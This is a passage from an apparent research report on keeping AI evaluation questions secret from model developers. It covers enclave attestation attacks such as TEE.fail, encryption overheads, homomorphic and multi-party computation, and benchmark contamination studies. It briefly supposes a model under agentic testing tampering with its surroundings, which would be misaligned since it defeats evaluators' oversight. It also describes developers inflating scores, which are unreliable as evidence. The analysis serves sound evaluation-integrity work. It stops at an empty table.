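An attacker with the key that signs Intel's attestation reports can forge a report for any software on any computer. The virology evaluator could find every fingerprint correct and still send its 500 questions to an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues also used a report from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation check while running AI software outside any enclave. Google's pilot relied on the same two technologies, Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential mode, although nothing suggests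 that anyone attacked it.

TEE.fail came a few weeks after two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap. SecurityWeek reports that those attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5. A server owner therefore couldn't solve the problem by upgrading to current hardware.

Attacks don't always require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that uses software alone to extract a root secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with this kind of enclave. AMD's design ties the signing key to the firmware version so that no one can pass off a machine with old, vulnerable firmware as up to date. Trask and colleagues rely on this protection when they argue that users can safely trust the closed lower layers. The attack defeats the protection on Milan, so an evaluator should at least refuse to use that generation.

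Intel and AMD do not intend their enclaves to prevent physical attacks, and SC Media reports that neither company planned to fix TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated an update can't change how existing chips encrypt memory, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The manufacturers' position is consistent with *AMD SEV-SNP*, which explains that a customer trusts whoever hosts the hardware not to attack it physically but distrusts whoever runs the software that manages the enclaves, although in most clouds the same company does both.

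This is a good answer for most customers. A cloud company has little reason to attack a bank's server and would lose the bank's business if caught. Chuang and colleagues tested systems for which the answer is much weaker, such as cryptocurrency networks that accept machines from strangers. A double-blind evaluation in the developer's own data centre falls between these cases. The evaluator knows who the host is and could sue it, but the host has a reason to want the questions.

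### When the developer owns the building

An attestation report shows what software a machine is running but not where the machine is or who can open it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding this information. The cloud company would sign a separate statement from a security chip in the server, and the evaluator would match it to the attestation report to confirm that the enclave is in one of the company's data centres. *TEE Anchor* (2026) would similarly let an organization vouch for its own machines, so that an attacker with a stolen key couldn't pass off another computer as one of them.

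Both proposals would stop an outsider from impersonating Google Cloud, but they would not help an evaluator who is worried about Google itself. They would prove that the enclave is in a Google building, but the evaluator already knows this and is worried because of it.

*Attestable Audit* recommends that no party with an incentive to cheat have physical access to the machine. Its preferred host is a neutral company, such as a cloud provider with tightly controlled data centres and no reason to attack either side. An evaluator following this advice would test Gemini on Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, for example, instead of Google's.

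Google might not agree, because Microsoft and Amazon compete with it in AI, and a malicious host could try to steal Gemini's weights as well as the questions. A developer would have a similar worry if the evaluator hosted the enclave. Since TEE.fail, a developer has to consider how much it trusts the people with physical access to the hardware, because it can no longer hope that the hardware will protect its weights from a determined host.

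The two sides would again need a neutral intermediary, but an enclave would make that intermediary easier to trust. To read either side's secrets, the intermediary would have to attack its own server, which is unlikely to happen by accident and would be hard to explain afterwards. A contract that forbids such an attack is therefore more convincing than a promise to delete logs.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator is protecting. For a set of colour-grid puzzles, an enclave in the developer's own data centre is probably enough. To steal the puzzles, Google would have to risk its entire confidential computing business for a better score on one benchmark. A government with classified questions about pathogens has more to lose, and would be wise to insist that the test run in a building that it or an ally controls. The enclave would then mainly protect the developer. It might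 be more willing to send its weights to a government server if stealing them required an attack on the hardware.

### How much slower an enclave is

Trask and colleagues write that their system loses less than 5 percent of its computing power to encryption. They didn't measure this in the pilot but took the figure from a 2023 Nvidia blog post. The report on the 2024 rehearsal also cites an estimate below 5 percent rather than a measurement.

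A later paper, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), reports a larger slowdown on the same type of Google machine. It compares two open models with and without confidential mode. With a steady stream of requests, confidential mode reduced total output per second by 15 percent for Mistral-7B and 17 percent for the larger Qwen3-30B. (The paper gives 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides the difference by the slower speed.) The average wait for the first piece of an answer rose by 22 and 28 percent, respectively.

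Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, explain why such results vary so much. They compared confidential and ordinary runs on a machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Encryption hardly slowed the calculations, but it slowed communication between the chips. Each instruction from the main processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. When a test program sent its 181 instructions one at a time, each step took 2.4 times as long as without encryption. When the program recorded the instructions and sent them as a single batch, the slowdown fell to 4 percent.

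The slowdown depends heavily on the software. On one GPU, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 35 to 39 percent with a standard program for serving models, and less than 1 percent after they modified it. On all eight GPUs, a well-configured model ran about 3 percent slower. Nvidia's old figure is achievable, but an evaluator who uses standard software shouldn't expect it.

Speed matters much less to an evaluator than to a company that serves millions of users. If the virology test normally took an hour, the slowdown that Wang and colleagues measured for the larger model would add about 13 minutes. Trask and colleagues see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, which fits the 2024 rehearsal, where people spent far longer on the procedure than the computer did.

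### Testing the largest models

The pilot used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which is much too small for a frontier model. Trask and colleagues expect evaluations of such models to need enclaves that span many machines.

A single existing machine could run a double-blind test of a much larger model than the pilot's Flash Lite. The eight B200s that Asad and Grunseid used have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory in total, enough for a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, with room left for the questions and answers. The largest model they tested had 397 billion parameters and ran well.

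Models that need several machines are harder to run in confidential mode. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly over a fast network. Confidential mode blocks this on the B200 system, so the data has to go through each machine's main processor and a slow encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows the model down. A new industry standard called TDISP should allow direct connections again, but their system didn't yet support it.

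Nvidia's other answer is a bigger machine, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack and encrypts every link between them. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft and ten other cloud providers among the adopters of Nvidia's confidential computing. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises speeds close to those of unencrypted systems, but this is the manufacturer's own claim, and Asad and Grunseid's experience suggests that much will depend on the software.

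With more chips, the evaluator also has more to verify. It needs assurance that every processor, GPU and network switch in the rack is genuine and correctly configured, since one compromised part might expose the data. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) includes a talk on Nvidia's attestation system that lists this among the challenges of moving to whole racks. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns of a risk to the developer as well, because the timing of messages between many GPUs could reveal something about a model's design even if the messages are encrypted.

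The code is probably the greater obstacle. Google found it too much work to make even a small Gemini model run using only inspectable operations. A developer's largest model may depend on even more proprietary software, and the developer would have to redo this work whenever that software changed. Unless a tool like the one in *Attestable Audit* can check the code automatically, evaluators of the largest models will probably have to accept some uninspected software, as AVERI did.

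For tests in which the model acts as an agent, the simulated company network, the planted password and the tools would also have to fit inside the enclave or run in another one. This would make the test safer as well as more private, because a model in an enclave with no internet connection couldn't break into a real website. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also stop a model that tampered with its surroundings, because the software's hash would change. But a standard attestation report describes the software as it was at launch, so the system would have to keep measuring itself while the test ran.

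### Buying access to a model in an enclave

Companies have begun to sell enclaves to ordinary customers, which could spare evaluators much of this work. In September 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere added an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service that runs models on dedicated machines for customers. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the encrypted version combines Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode and costs no more than the standard one. Cohere claims that neither it nor the cloud company can read a customer's data.

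An evaluator could test a Cohere model this way without negotiating a special agreement. Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the model so that independent auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export anything. This would avoid the problem Google had with its proprietary code. Intel also checks each machine's configuration when it starts, so Cohere isn't the only one vouching for its enclave. However, the tests that most need protection usually concern the most capable models, and Cohere promotes its models more for their security than for their capability.

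Larger companies use similar designs for consumer services. In June 2026 Apple extended *Private Cloud Compute* to servers in Google's data centres, and Google Cloud (2026) says the two companies worked with Intel and Nvidia to meet Apple's privacy requirements. Google's own service, Private AI Compute, runs on its TPU chips. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days reviewing the service for Google but did not review the part that uses AMD's enclaves. The method is also being adopted in medicine. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MedPerf can now evaluate medical models in Google's enclaves without exposing the patient data or the model's code.

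If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google offered its best model in this form, an evaluator could use the same private channel as any other customer. The developer would first have to decide how to detect misuse in traffic it can't read, perhaps with monitors that run inside the enclave. The evaluator would also need to know how often it could check the enclave. Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the system verifies itself for each request or only when it starts. If the developer replaced the software during the test, an evaluator that had checked only at the start might not notice.

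## The view that the queries themselves should be encrypted

An enclave hides the evaluator's questions only if the chip's keys stay secret, and TEE.fail showed that someone with access to the server can extract them. Supporters of encrypted queries want protection that doesn't depend on the security of a chip or building. The evaluator would encrypt its questions and keep the key, so the questions would never exist as readable text on a machine the developer controls. The developer would run its model directly on the encrypted questions and return encrypted answers that only the evaluator could read.

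*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes this confidentiality as mathematical because it requires no trust in the hardware, the software or anyone's promise not to collude. The evaluator would have to trust only its own computer and the difficulty of a well-studied mathematical problem. Even if the developer logged everything it received and a court ordered it to hand over the logs, no questions would be exposed. In the notation of Bucknall and colleagues, P_E ∩ I_M would stay empty whether or not the developer kept its promises.

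Calculations on encrypted data can take thousands of times longer than ordinary ones, so researchers have mostly tried encrypted queries with models much smaller than those evaluators now test.

### A weighted sum on encrypted inputs

Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose the evaluator has two inputs, 1 and 2, and the developer has a model with two secret weights, 2 and 3. The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, so the answer should be 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8.

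The method below is a simplified version of the one that Yang and Liu (2026), in *CipherGenome*, use for a model of genetic sequences. Both sides keep only the last three digits of every result, so 2,348 becomes 348. The evaluator chooses a secret key, here 7, and multiplies its inputs by 100 to leave room for some noise. For each input it draws a random number called a mask, multiplies the mask by the key, and adds the enlarged input and a little random noise:

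- For input 1, with mask 321 and noise 1, it computes 321 × 7 + 100 + 1 = 2,348 and keeps 348.
- For input 2, with mask 456 and noise 2, it computes 456 × 7 + 200 + 2 = 3,394 and keeps 394.

The evaluator sends the pairs (321, 348) and (456, 394). The developer multiplies the first pair by 2 and the second by 3, then adds the results modulo 1,000. The masks give 2 × 321 + 3 × 456 = 2,010, which becomes 10. The other two numbers give 2 × 348 + 3 × 394 = 1,878, which becomes 878. The developer returns the pair (10, 878). The evaluator removes the mask by computing 878 − 10 × 7 = 808, divides by 100, and rounds to 8.

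| Step | What the evaluator sees | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Inputs 1 and 2, key 7 | Weights 2 and 3 |
| The evaluator encrypts and sends its inputs | (321, 348) and (456, 394) | (321, 348) and (456, 394) |
| The developer applies its weights | Nothing new | (10, 878) |
| The evaluator decrypts the result | (10, 878), then 808, then 8 | Nothing new |

The developer did all of the model's computation without seeing 1, 2 or 8. It could break this toy version by trying every possible key, but Yang and Liu's keys consist of 2,048 numbers, and their arithmetic wraps around at 2^48, about 281 trillion, instead of 1,000. The noise is also needed, because without it a developer who correctly guessed enough of the inputs could work out the key with ordinary algebra.

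The weights are a little less safe. Both the returned mask and the leftover noise depend on them, so a scheme that protects a closed model has to add more randomness to the reply. The evaluator can also learn about the weights from the answers. If it sends the inputs 1 and 0, it gets back 2, which is the first weight. A real model has billions of weights, and they are harder to recover, but Jayashankar and colleagues note that encryption does not stop a user from copying a model through its answers.

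### Why a language model is much harder

A language model consists largely of weighted sums like this one, but it also has non-linear steps between them. One of these, softmax, turns a list of scores into proportions, which requires exponentials and division. CKKS, the encryption scheme that most of this work uses, can only add numbers, multiply them and shift their positions in a list. Programmers therefore have to replace each non-linear step with a polynomial, a formula made of additions and multiplications. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses a polynomial of degree 47 for just one of these steps.

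Noise is another obstacle. In the small example it grew from 1 and 2 to 8. If it had passed 50, the evaluator would have rounded the result to 9. A language model passes its data through dozens of layers, each with many multiplications, but encrypted numbers can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row. With Kanpak and Unat's settings, the limit is 13.

After that the developer has to refresh each encrypted number, a step called bootstrapping. The developer runs the decryption procedure on the encrypted number using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a fresh encryption of the same value without seeing it. On one Nvidia H100 GPU, each refresh took 0.37 seconds, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 5,890 refreshes to put one short prompt through Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The weights also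 take up much more space in the format that encrypted arithmetic needs. For Llama 3 8B they would have filled 112 terabytes, but the team compressed them to just under one terabyte.

A model generates its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The evaluator could decrypt the model's output after every step, choose the next token and send it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat calculate that the evaluator would then have to stay online for 4.7 hours to get 16 tokens from GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. They built the first system that runs the whole loop, including the choice of each token, on the server's GPUs. Because the chosen token stays encrypted, the server has to process every entry in the model's vocabulary at each step. The server also can't detect the end of an answer, so the evaluator has to fix the length in advance.

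### Splitting the question into random shares

Secure multi-party computation avoids much of this arithmetic by splitting the work between two or more computers, none of which holds all the data. Trask and colleagues achieve the same effect with hardware, using an enclave.

The evaluator splits each input into two random shares that add up to it. If it again keeps only the last three digits of each sum, it could split 1 into 618 and 383, which add up to 1,001. It could split 2 into 274 and 728, which add up to 1,002. It keeps 618 and 274 and sends the developer 383 and 728, which look like random numbers and reveal nothing about the inputs.

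If both sides knew the weights, each could now do its part of the calculation alone. The evaluator would compute 2 × 618 + 3 × 274 = 2,058 and keep only the last three digits, which gives 58. The developer would compute 2 × 383 + 3 × 728 = 2,950 and keep 950. The developer would send its 950 to the evaluator, who would add 58 to get 1,008 and again keep the last three digits, which gives 8.

To keep the weights secret, the developer has to split them into shares too. Multiplying a shared weight by a shared input requires the two sides to exchange messages and use up random numbers prepared beforehand, and the non-linear steps need many more exchanges. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) needed 160 gigabytes of this prepared material for a single pass over 64 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B. The material can be used only once, because hiding two numbers with the same mask would reveal the difference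 between them.

The fastest systems, including this one, rely on a trusted dealer to prepare the random numbers. If the dealer colluded with the developer, the two could recover the questions. Ma and colleagues also assume that the two computers belong to parties who don't collude. The evaluator can ensure this by running one of the computers itself, but it then needs roughly as much hardware as the developer devotes to the test.

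### An early comparison of the options

In *TRUCE* (2024), Rajore, Chandran and colleagues at Microsoft Research India applied these techniques to AI benchmarks. They built an open-source platform that let the owners of a model and a benchmark choose among five arrangements, depending on whom they trusted. The owners could trust the model's owner and use its API, trust the benchmark's owner to host an open model, or give both the model and the benchmark to a trusted third party. If they trusted none of these, they could use an enclave or multi-party computation.

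The researchers timed the last three arrangements with Llama 2 7B on a test of predicting the final word of a passage. Each item took 0.053 seconds on a third party's ordinary machine, 0.054 seconds in an enclave and 12.27 seconds with multi-party computation, about 230 times as long as either of the others. Over 5,153 items, multi-party computation exchanged about 199,000 gigabytes, or about 39 per item. The other two required sending only the model and the test to one machine, about 26 gigabytes in total.

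Rajore and colleagues called the delay negligible for enclaves and "tractable" for cryptography. That was fair for one-word answers and two computers joined by a 24-gigabit link. On a one-gigabit office connection, 39 gigabytes would take about five minutes to transfer. They also pointed out that in all five arrangements, outsiders can't judge the quality of a benchmark they aren't allowed to see, and proposed ways for an auditor to check it.

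### How long encrypted queries take now

The most relevant recent timings are for Llama 3 8B. Jayashankar and colleagues ran an encrypted 128-token prompt through it and got the first token of the answer in 43 seconds on eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, or 241 seconds on one. Without encryption, one B200 took 0.02 seconds. They didn't generate any further tokens. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) estimated that each later token takes 1.61 minutes on one older A100, but they added up the timings of separate parts instead of running the whole model.

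| System | Model | GPUs | Time | Data exchanged | Weights hidden from the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 8 B200 | 43 s to the first token | Encrypted prompt and answer | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 1 A100 | 97 s per later token (estimate) | Encrypted prompt and answer | Yes |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 1 H100 | 4,630 s for the prompt step, then 544 s per token | Encrypted prompt and answer | Yes |
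| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 RTX PRO 6000 | 10.6 s per pass over 64 tokens | 160 GB of prepared material, plus messages during the run | Not by default |
| Yang and Liu | Genome model, 15.1 billion parameters | 2 H100 | 6.9 s per 1,024 tokens | About 9 MB per token | No |

The homomorphic systems in the first three rows need little communication during a test. The evaluator only has to supply a set of special keys beforehand, which typically total 10 to 50 gigabytes, according to Jayashankar and colleagues.

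These figures can't be used to rank the methods. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, compared 62 systems for running models on private inputs. Of the 1,891 possible pairs, they found only one whose published results could be compared directly. The systems in the other pairs differed in what they protected, which parties had to be trusted or which overheads were counted. In the table, for example, Kanpak and Unat project at least 1,569 seconds per later token for Llama 3 8B, 16 times the estimate by Yu and colleagues, even though Kanpak and Unat assume a newer GPU. They used a slower method of refreshing encrypted numbers and included the time needed to choose each token under encryption.

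Whether these systems are fast enough for an evaluator depends on the length of the answers. If the 500 virology questions were multiple-choice and the model replied immediately with a letter, Jayashankar and colleagues' system could finish them in about six hours, which is fast enough for a test. But if each answer ran to 300 tokens, the model would have to produce 150,000. On a single GPU, that would take five and a half months at Yu and colleagues' speed and more than seven years at Kanpak and Unat's. Using more GPUs would shorten the wait but not lower the total cost. Models that reason at length before answering, or work for hours as agents, produce far more text.

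These times are all for small models. Das and colleagues found that the largest model anyone had run with conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record that had stood since 2024. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model evaluators can now download, has 320 billion. For a model with 405 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project between 6 minutes and 23 hours per token, depending on the method. The fastest method would also exchange about 188 gigabytes per token and use up 4.9 terabytes of prepared material.

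Their upper figure may be too pessimistic, because they based it on NEXUS, an older homomorphic system. Jayashankar and colleagues estimate that their own system is about 86 times faster than NEXUS on the same number of A100s. Supporters can reasonably expect more gains like this. But even a hundredfold improvement on the 43-second result would leave encrypted use about 20 times slower than ordinary use on a single GPU, while using eight times the hardware.

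An evaluator also wants to test the model customers use, but the polynomials change that model slightly. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Yu and colleagues' approximated Llama scored 71.6 percent on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, against 71.3 percent for the original. Kanpak and Unat tried 13 prompts on a very small model, and the encrypted version chose a different first token for one of them. Their system always picks the highest-scoring token, so an evaluator couldn't use it to sample different answers to the same question.

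#### Shortcuts that give up the weights

Yang and Liu's system is much faster than the homomorphic ones because the user's computer handles the non-linear steps, on decrypted numbers, and leaves only the weighted sums to the servers. This division of work is possible because the weights are public. The servers never need polynomials or bootstrapping, and the whole process takes about five times as long as ordinary use (6.85 seconds against 1.33).

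A developer could try dividing the work the same way with a closed model, but would risk exposing the weights. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a system that keeps the weights on the server while the user helps with the calculation. A determined user could recover the weights piece by piece with ordinary statistics, because the user sees the inputs and outputs of each part of the model. The system was also slow, taking 1.86 hours per example.

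The shortcut could still help evaluators who test open-weight models on rented GPUs, because a design like Yang and Liu's would let them keep their questions hidden from the cloud company. In Yang and Liu's tests, a server could reconstruct 99.8 percent of the input from the model's first layer when it received unencrypted data, but did no better than chance when the data was encrypted.

### Zero-knowledge audits and Hashmarks

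Some other cryptographic proposals that sound as if they would hide an evaluator's questions instead protect the developer's model or data. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) applies these proofs to test scores. The developer runs its secret model on a test and publishes a proof that its weights earned the reported score. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) extends the idea to training data. The developer commits to its data and weights in advance, then answers an auditor's request with a result and a proof that the result is correct.

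Both schemes hide the model from the auditor. The developer runs the audit, so it has to see the auditor's questions. In the virology test, the public could be sure that the developer hadn't invented the score, but the developer would have all 500 questions.

Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) protects the answers. The benchmark's makers publish each question with a hash of the correct answer, the same kind of fingerprint that enclaves use to identify software. Anyone can hash a model's answer and see whether the two match, but nobody can read the correct answer from the hash. This is useful when publishing the answers would be dangerous, as in a benchmark about pathogens. But the questions are public, so a developer can train on them once it has worked out the answers. The method also requires each answer to have one exact spelling, and an outsider can uncover a short answer by hashing every plausible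 guess.

### What encryption leaves open

Encryption hides what the evaluator asks, but the developer still sees which account is asking, when, and how much. Jayashankar and colleagues' system does not protect the length of the prompt, the number of tokens generated, or the identity of the model. An ordinary customer account would also no longer disguise a test, because a batch of 500 encrypted requests would be conspicuous as long as hardly any customers encrypt theirs.

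Traffic patterns can reveal something about the content. Yang and Liu's model is divided into specialised parts called experts, and each piece of input goes to only a few of them. The number of pieces sent to each expert was enough to identify, with 55 percent accuracy, which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from, compared with 6 percent by chance. Adding dummy data to even out the numbers reduced the accuracy to 9 percent and made the system 20 percent slower.

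As with an enclave, the evaluator also needs separate proof that the right model answered. In the small example, the developer could have used the weights 2 and 2 instead of 2 and 3. The evaluator would have decrypted 6 and could not have detected the change. Most of the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed assume that both sides follow the agreed procedure.

Zero-knowledge proofs and related methods are useful here, and some now add little time to a model's run. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), producing and checking a proof added about 1 percent to a 10-second run of Llama 2 13B. That run was unencrypted, however, and a proof for an encrypted run would have to cover a far larger calculation.

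Lastly, the developer's content filters can't read an encrypted question or its answer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private queries may make abuse harder to prevent. They suggest limiting who can use such a service and how often, and checking answers at points where someone is authorised to see them. The developer could run a filter on the encrypted question, just as it runs the model, but the result would also be encrypted, and only the evaluator could read it.

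## How much does exposure spoil a test?

An evaluator has to spend time and money to host a model, run it in an enclave or encrypt the queries. A government with classified questions may accept the expense just to keep them secret, but for most benchmark makers the decision depends on how much a model's score rises once its developer has seen the questions. A contract is enough if an occasional leak adds little, but not if it adds ten points, because one careless engineer can then spoil a test that took a year to write.

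Test items can reach a model's training data in two ways. Developers gather text from the web, where people publish benchmarks, copy them and discuss the answers. A developer could also take private queries from its own logs. Outsiders know much more about the first route, because they can search the few training sets that developers have made public but can't search anyone's logs. Experiments with published tests still help to show how a leak could spoil a private test, since a model learns from a text the same way wherever it came from.

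### Planting a test in the training data

The cleanest way to measure the effect of exposure is to train one model with the test in its training data and another without it, then compare them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, did this with MATH, a public benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained language models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text. At each size, they compared a model trained without the test set to models whose training text included between 1 and 3,162 copies of it.

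Models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores rose close to the maximum, but the models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. Even heavily contaminated models scored almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording.

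An evaluator can quickly put a hundred copies of a question in a developer's logs. If the virology evaluator asks each of its 500 questions 20 times to average out chance, and tests five models from the same developer, that developer's servers receive each question 100 times. If the developer removed exact duplicates before training, only one copy of each question would remain.

The test set's share of the training text probably matters as well as the number of copies. The largest of these models trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and 100 copies of the test set made up about 2 percent of that. The same 100 copies would make up about 0.0005 percent of a 30-trillion-token training run. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training for longer on fresh text diluted the effect of contamination. But they also found that larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same number of copies,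 so their results don't show how many copies it would take to produce a similar gain in a frontier model.

The researchers measured how well each model predicted the text of the official solutions. Almost every model trained on just one copy did better than the researchers estimate an uncontaminated model could with unlimited computing power. Someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word might therefore detect a leak too small to change the score.

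The memorised answers were also easily disrupted. Models usually choose each word with some randomness. At a typical setting, this randomness cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models that had seen 10 copies or fewer. The drop was largest for long solutions. A multiple-choice test, where a model has to remember only one letter, is probably easier to spoil than a test that asks for long proofs.

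The main limitation is that the models were small: the largest had about a thousandth as many parameters as GLM-5.3. Without contamination, they could solve almost none of the problems, so the experiment can't show how contamination affects a model that can already get partway to the answer, as frontier models usually can.

### Near-copies

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used larger models and reached a more worrying result. They studied near-copies of test items, which they call semantic duplicates. A near-copy is worded differently from the test item, but a model that learns to solve one can solve the other. For example, a test problem might ask for a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data might contain the same exercise in different words.

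The researchers split each of three benchmarks in half. The benchmarks were MuSR (reasoning problems told as stories), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), and MBPP (short programming tasks). They trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, on copies or near-copies of one half of each benchmark, then tested it on the original items from both halves.

| Benchmark | Extra training material | Score on the half it copied | Score on the other half |
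|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | n/a | 66.0% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR | Near-copies (three kinds) | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | None | n/a | 36.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic | Near-copies (four kinds) | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP | None | n/a | 46.4% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | Near-copies | 55.1% | 53.6% |

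The last column matters most to an evaluator with a held-out test set. On MuSR, Olmo 3 gained about 20 points on questions it had never seen in any form, because it had practised on others of the same kind. Its score on a related set of detective puzzles didn't change, which suggests that it had learned how to do MuSR and not how to reason better. That evidence is weak, though, because the model was close to guessing on the detective puzzles throughout. The other two benchmarks show how much the effect varies. Near-copies of ZebraLogic puzzles didn't help the model and sometimes hurt its performance.

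These experiments deliberately used heavy exposure. To imitate ordinary training, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how often near-copies of a given MBPP problem appear in Olmo 3's data (about 4 in 10,000 examples) and applied that rate to MuSR. They mixed 500 near-copies of half the MuSR items into 10,000 training examples. On the unseen half, three models from two families scored 10 to 11 points higher than they did after clean training. However, the models went through the data ten times, and MuSR-like problems made up 5 percent of it. Part of Olmo 3's gain also arose because its score fell after clean training.

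If a developer added the 500 virology questions to a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, the questions would make up the same 5 percent as in the experiment. In a set of a million examples, they would make up 0.05 percent, a share the experiment didn't test. The developer would also need answers to train on, and its logs would hold only the tested model's attempts, many of them wrong. That may not be much of an obstacle, because the developer could have its own best model write worked solutions, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in these experiments.

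Rewording removed the whole gain in one study and hardly mattered in the other, probably because the models and the stage of training differed. Very small models in their first round of training could only memorise text, whereas competent models in a later round, with worked solutions to learn from, picked up the method. An engineer who collects realistic prompts from logs would most likely use them in a later round, where a small amount of data can have a large effect.

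A developer can also try in good faith to remove test items from its training data and fail. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting the original questions leaves behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data based on them. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the near-copies they had found through filters that several developers have publicly described. The best filter removed 6.5 percent of the near-copies of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Together, the filters removed 11 percent of those and less than 1 percent of the near-copies of MBPP. But training on texts that were merely about similar subjects produced no gain, so training a model on a virology textbook does not spoil a virology test.

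### How strong the evidence is for each route

The evidence that models train on published test items is strong. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least half of ZebraLogic's test set in Olmo 3's training data. The Olmo team had used ZebraLogic to report the model's ability, and has since corrected the mistake. The researchers also found near-copies of every MBPP test problem and of 76 percent of the CodeForces problems. The Olmo team was careful, and outsiders could catch the error only because the team publishes its training data, so closed models may well be at least as contaminated. In a 2024 study cited by Trask and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found signs of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested.

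No one has publicly documented a developer training on an evaluator's private queries from its logs. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because only the developer could normally find out. Some evaluators plan for the risk. Scale AI, which runs leaderboards based on private prompts, warns readers when a developer may already have seen a prompt set in its API logs.

Consumer chats are more exposed than API traffic. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that contractors on an OpenAI project read real ChatGPT conversations, and that opting out of helping to improve the model does not remove a user's earlier chats. Evaluators sometimes test models through consumer chats. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the research group tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website when the API kept timing out. The confidentiality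 of its questions then depended on ChatGPT account settings.

Developers can also inflate a score without seeing any questions. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Singh and colleagues found that one leading developer had tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on the public's votes, and then published only the best one. If the 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, luck alone would put the best score about 20 points above the variants' true level. Encrypting the queries would not prevent this, but the leaderboard could limit private entries or require developers to publish every result.

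### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In the best-known case of a developer holding a private test, the developer got access by funding the test, not through query logs. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see all the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was involved. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to tell them, and has since admitted that it should have been more open.

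In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, an Epoch representative wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. The representative added that OpenAI's staff had publicly called the benchmark "strongly held out" and that developers benefit from clean tests. The last point is fair, because a company that trains on a benchmark can no longer use it to tell whether its models are improving.

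FrontierMath involves far more exposure than an ordinary log, since OpenAI had the answers as well as the questions. If exposure inflated scores a lot, the effect should be visible here. Epoch checked for this by comparing scores on the two groups of problems. The table uses its results for GPT-5.2 Pro and those in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 is the hardest level.

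| Model | Problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solution | Solved, where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
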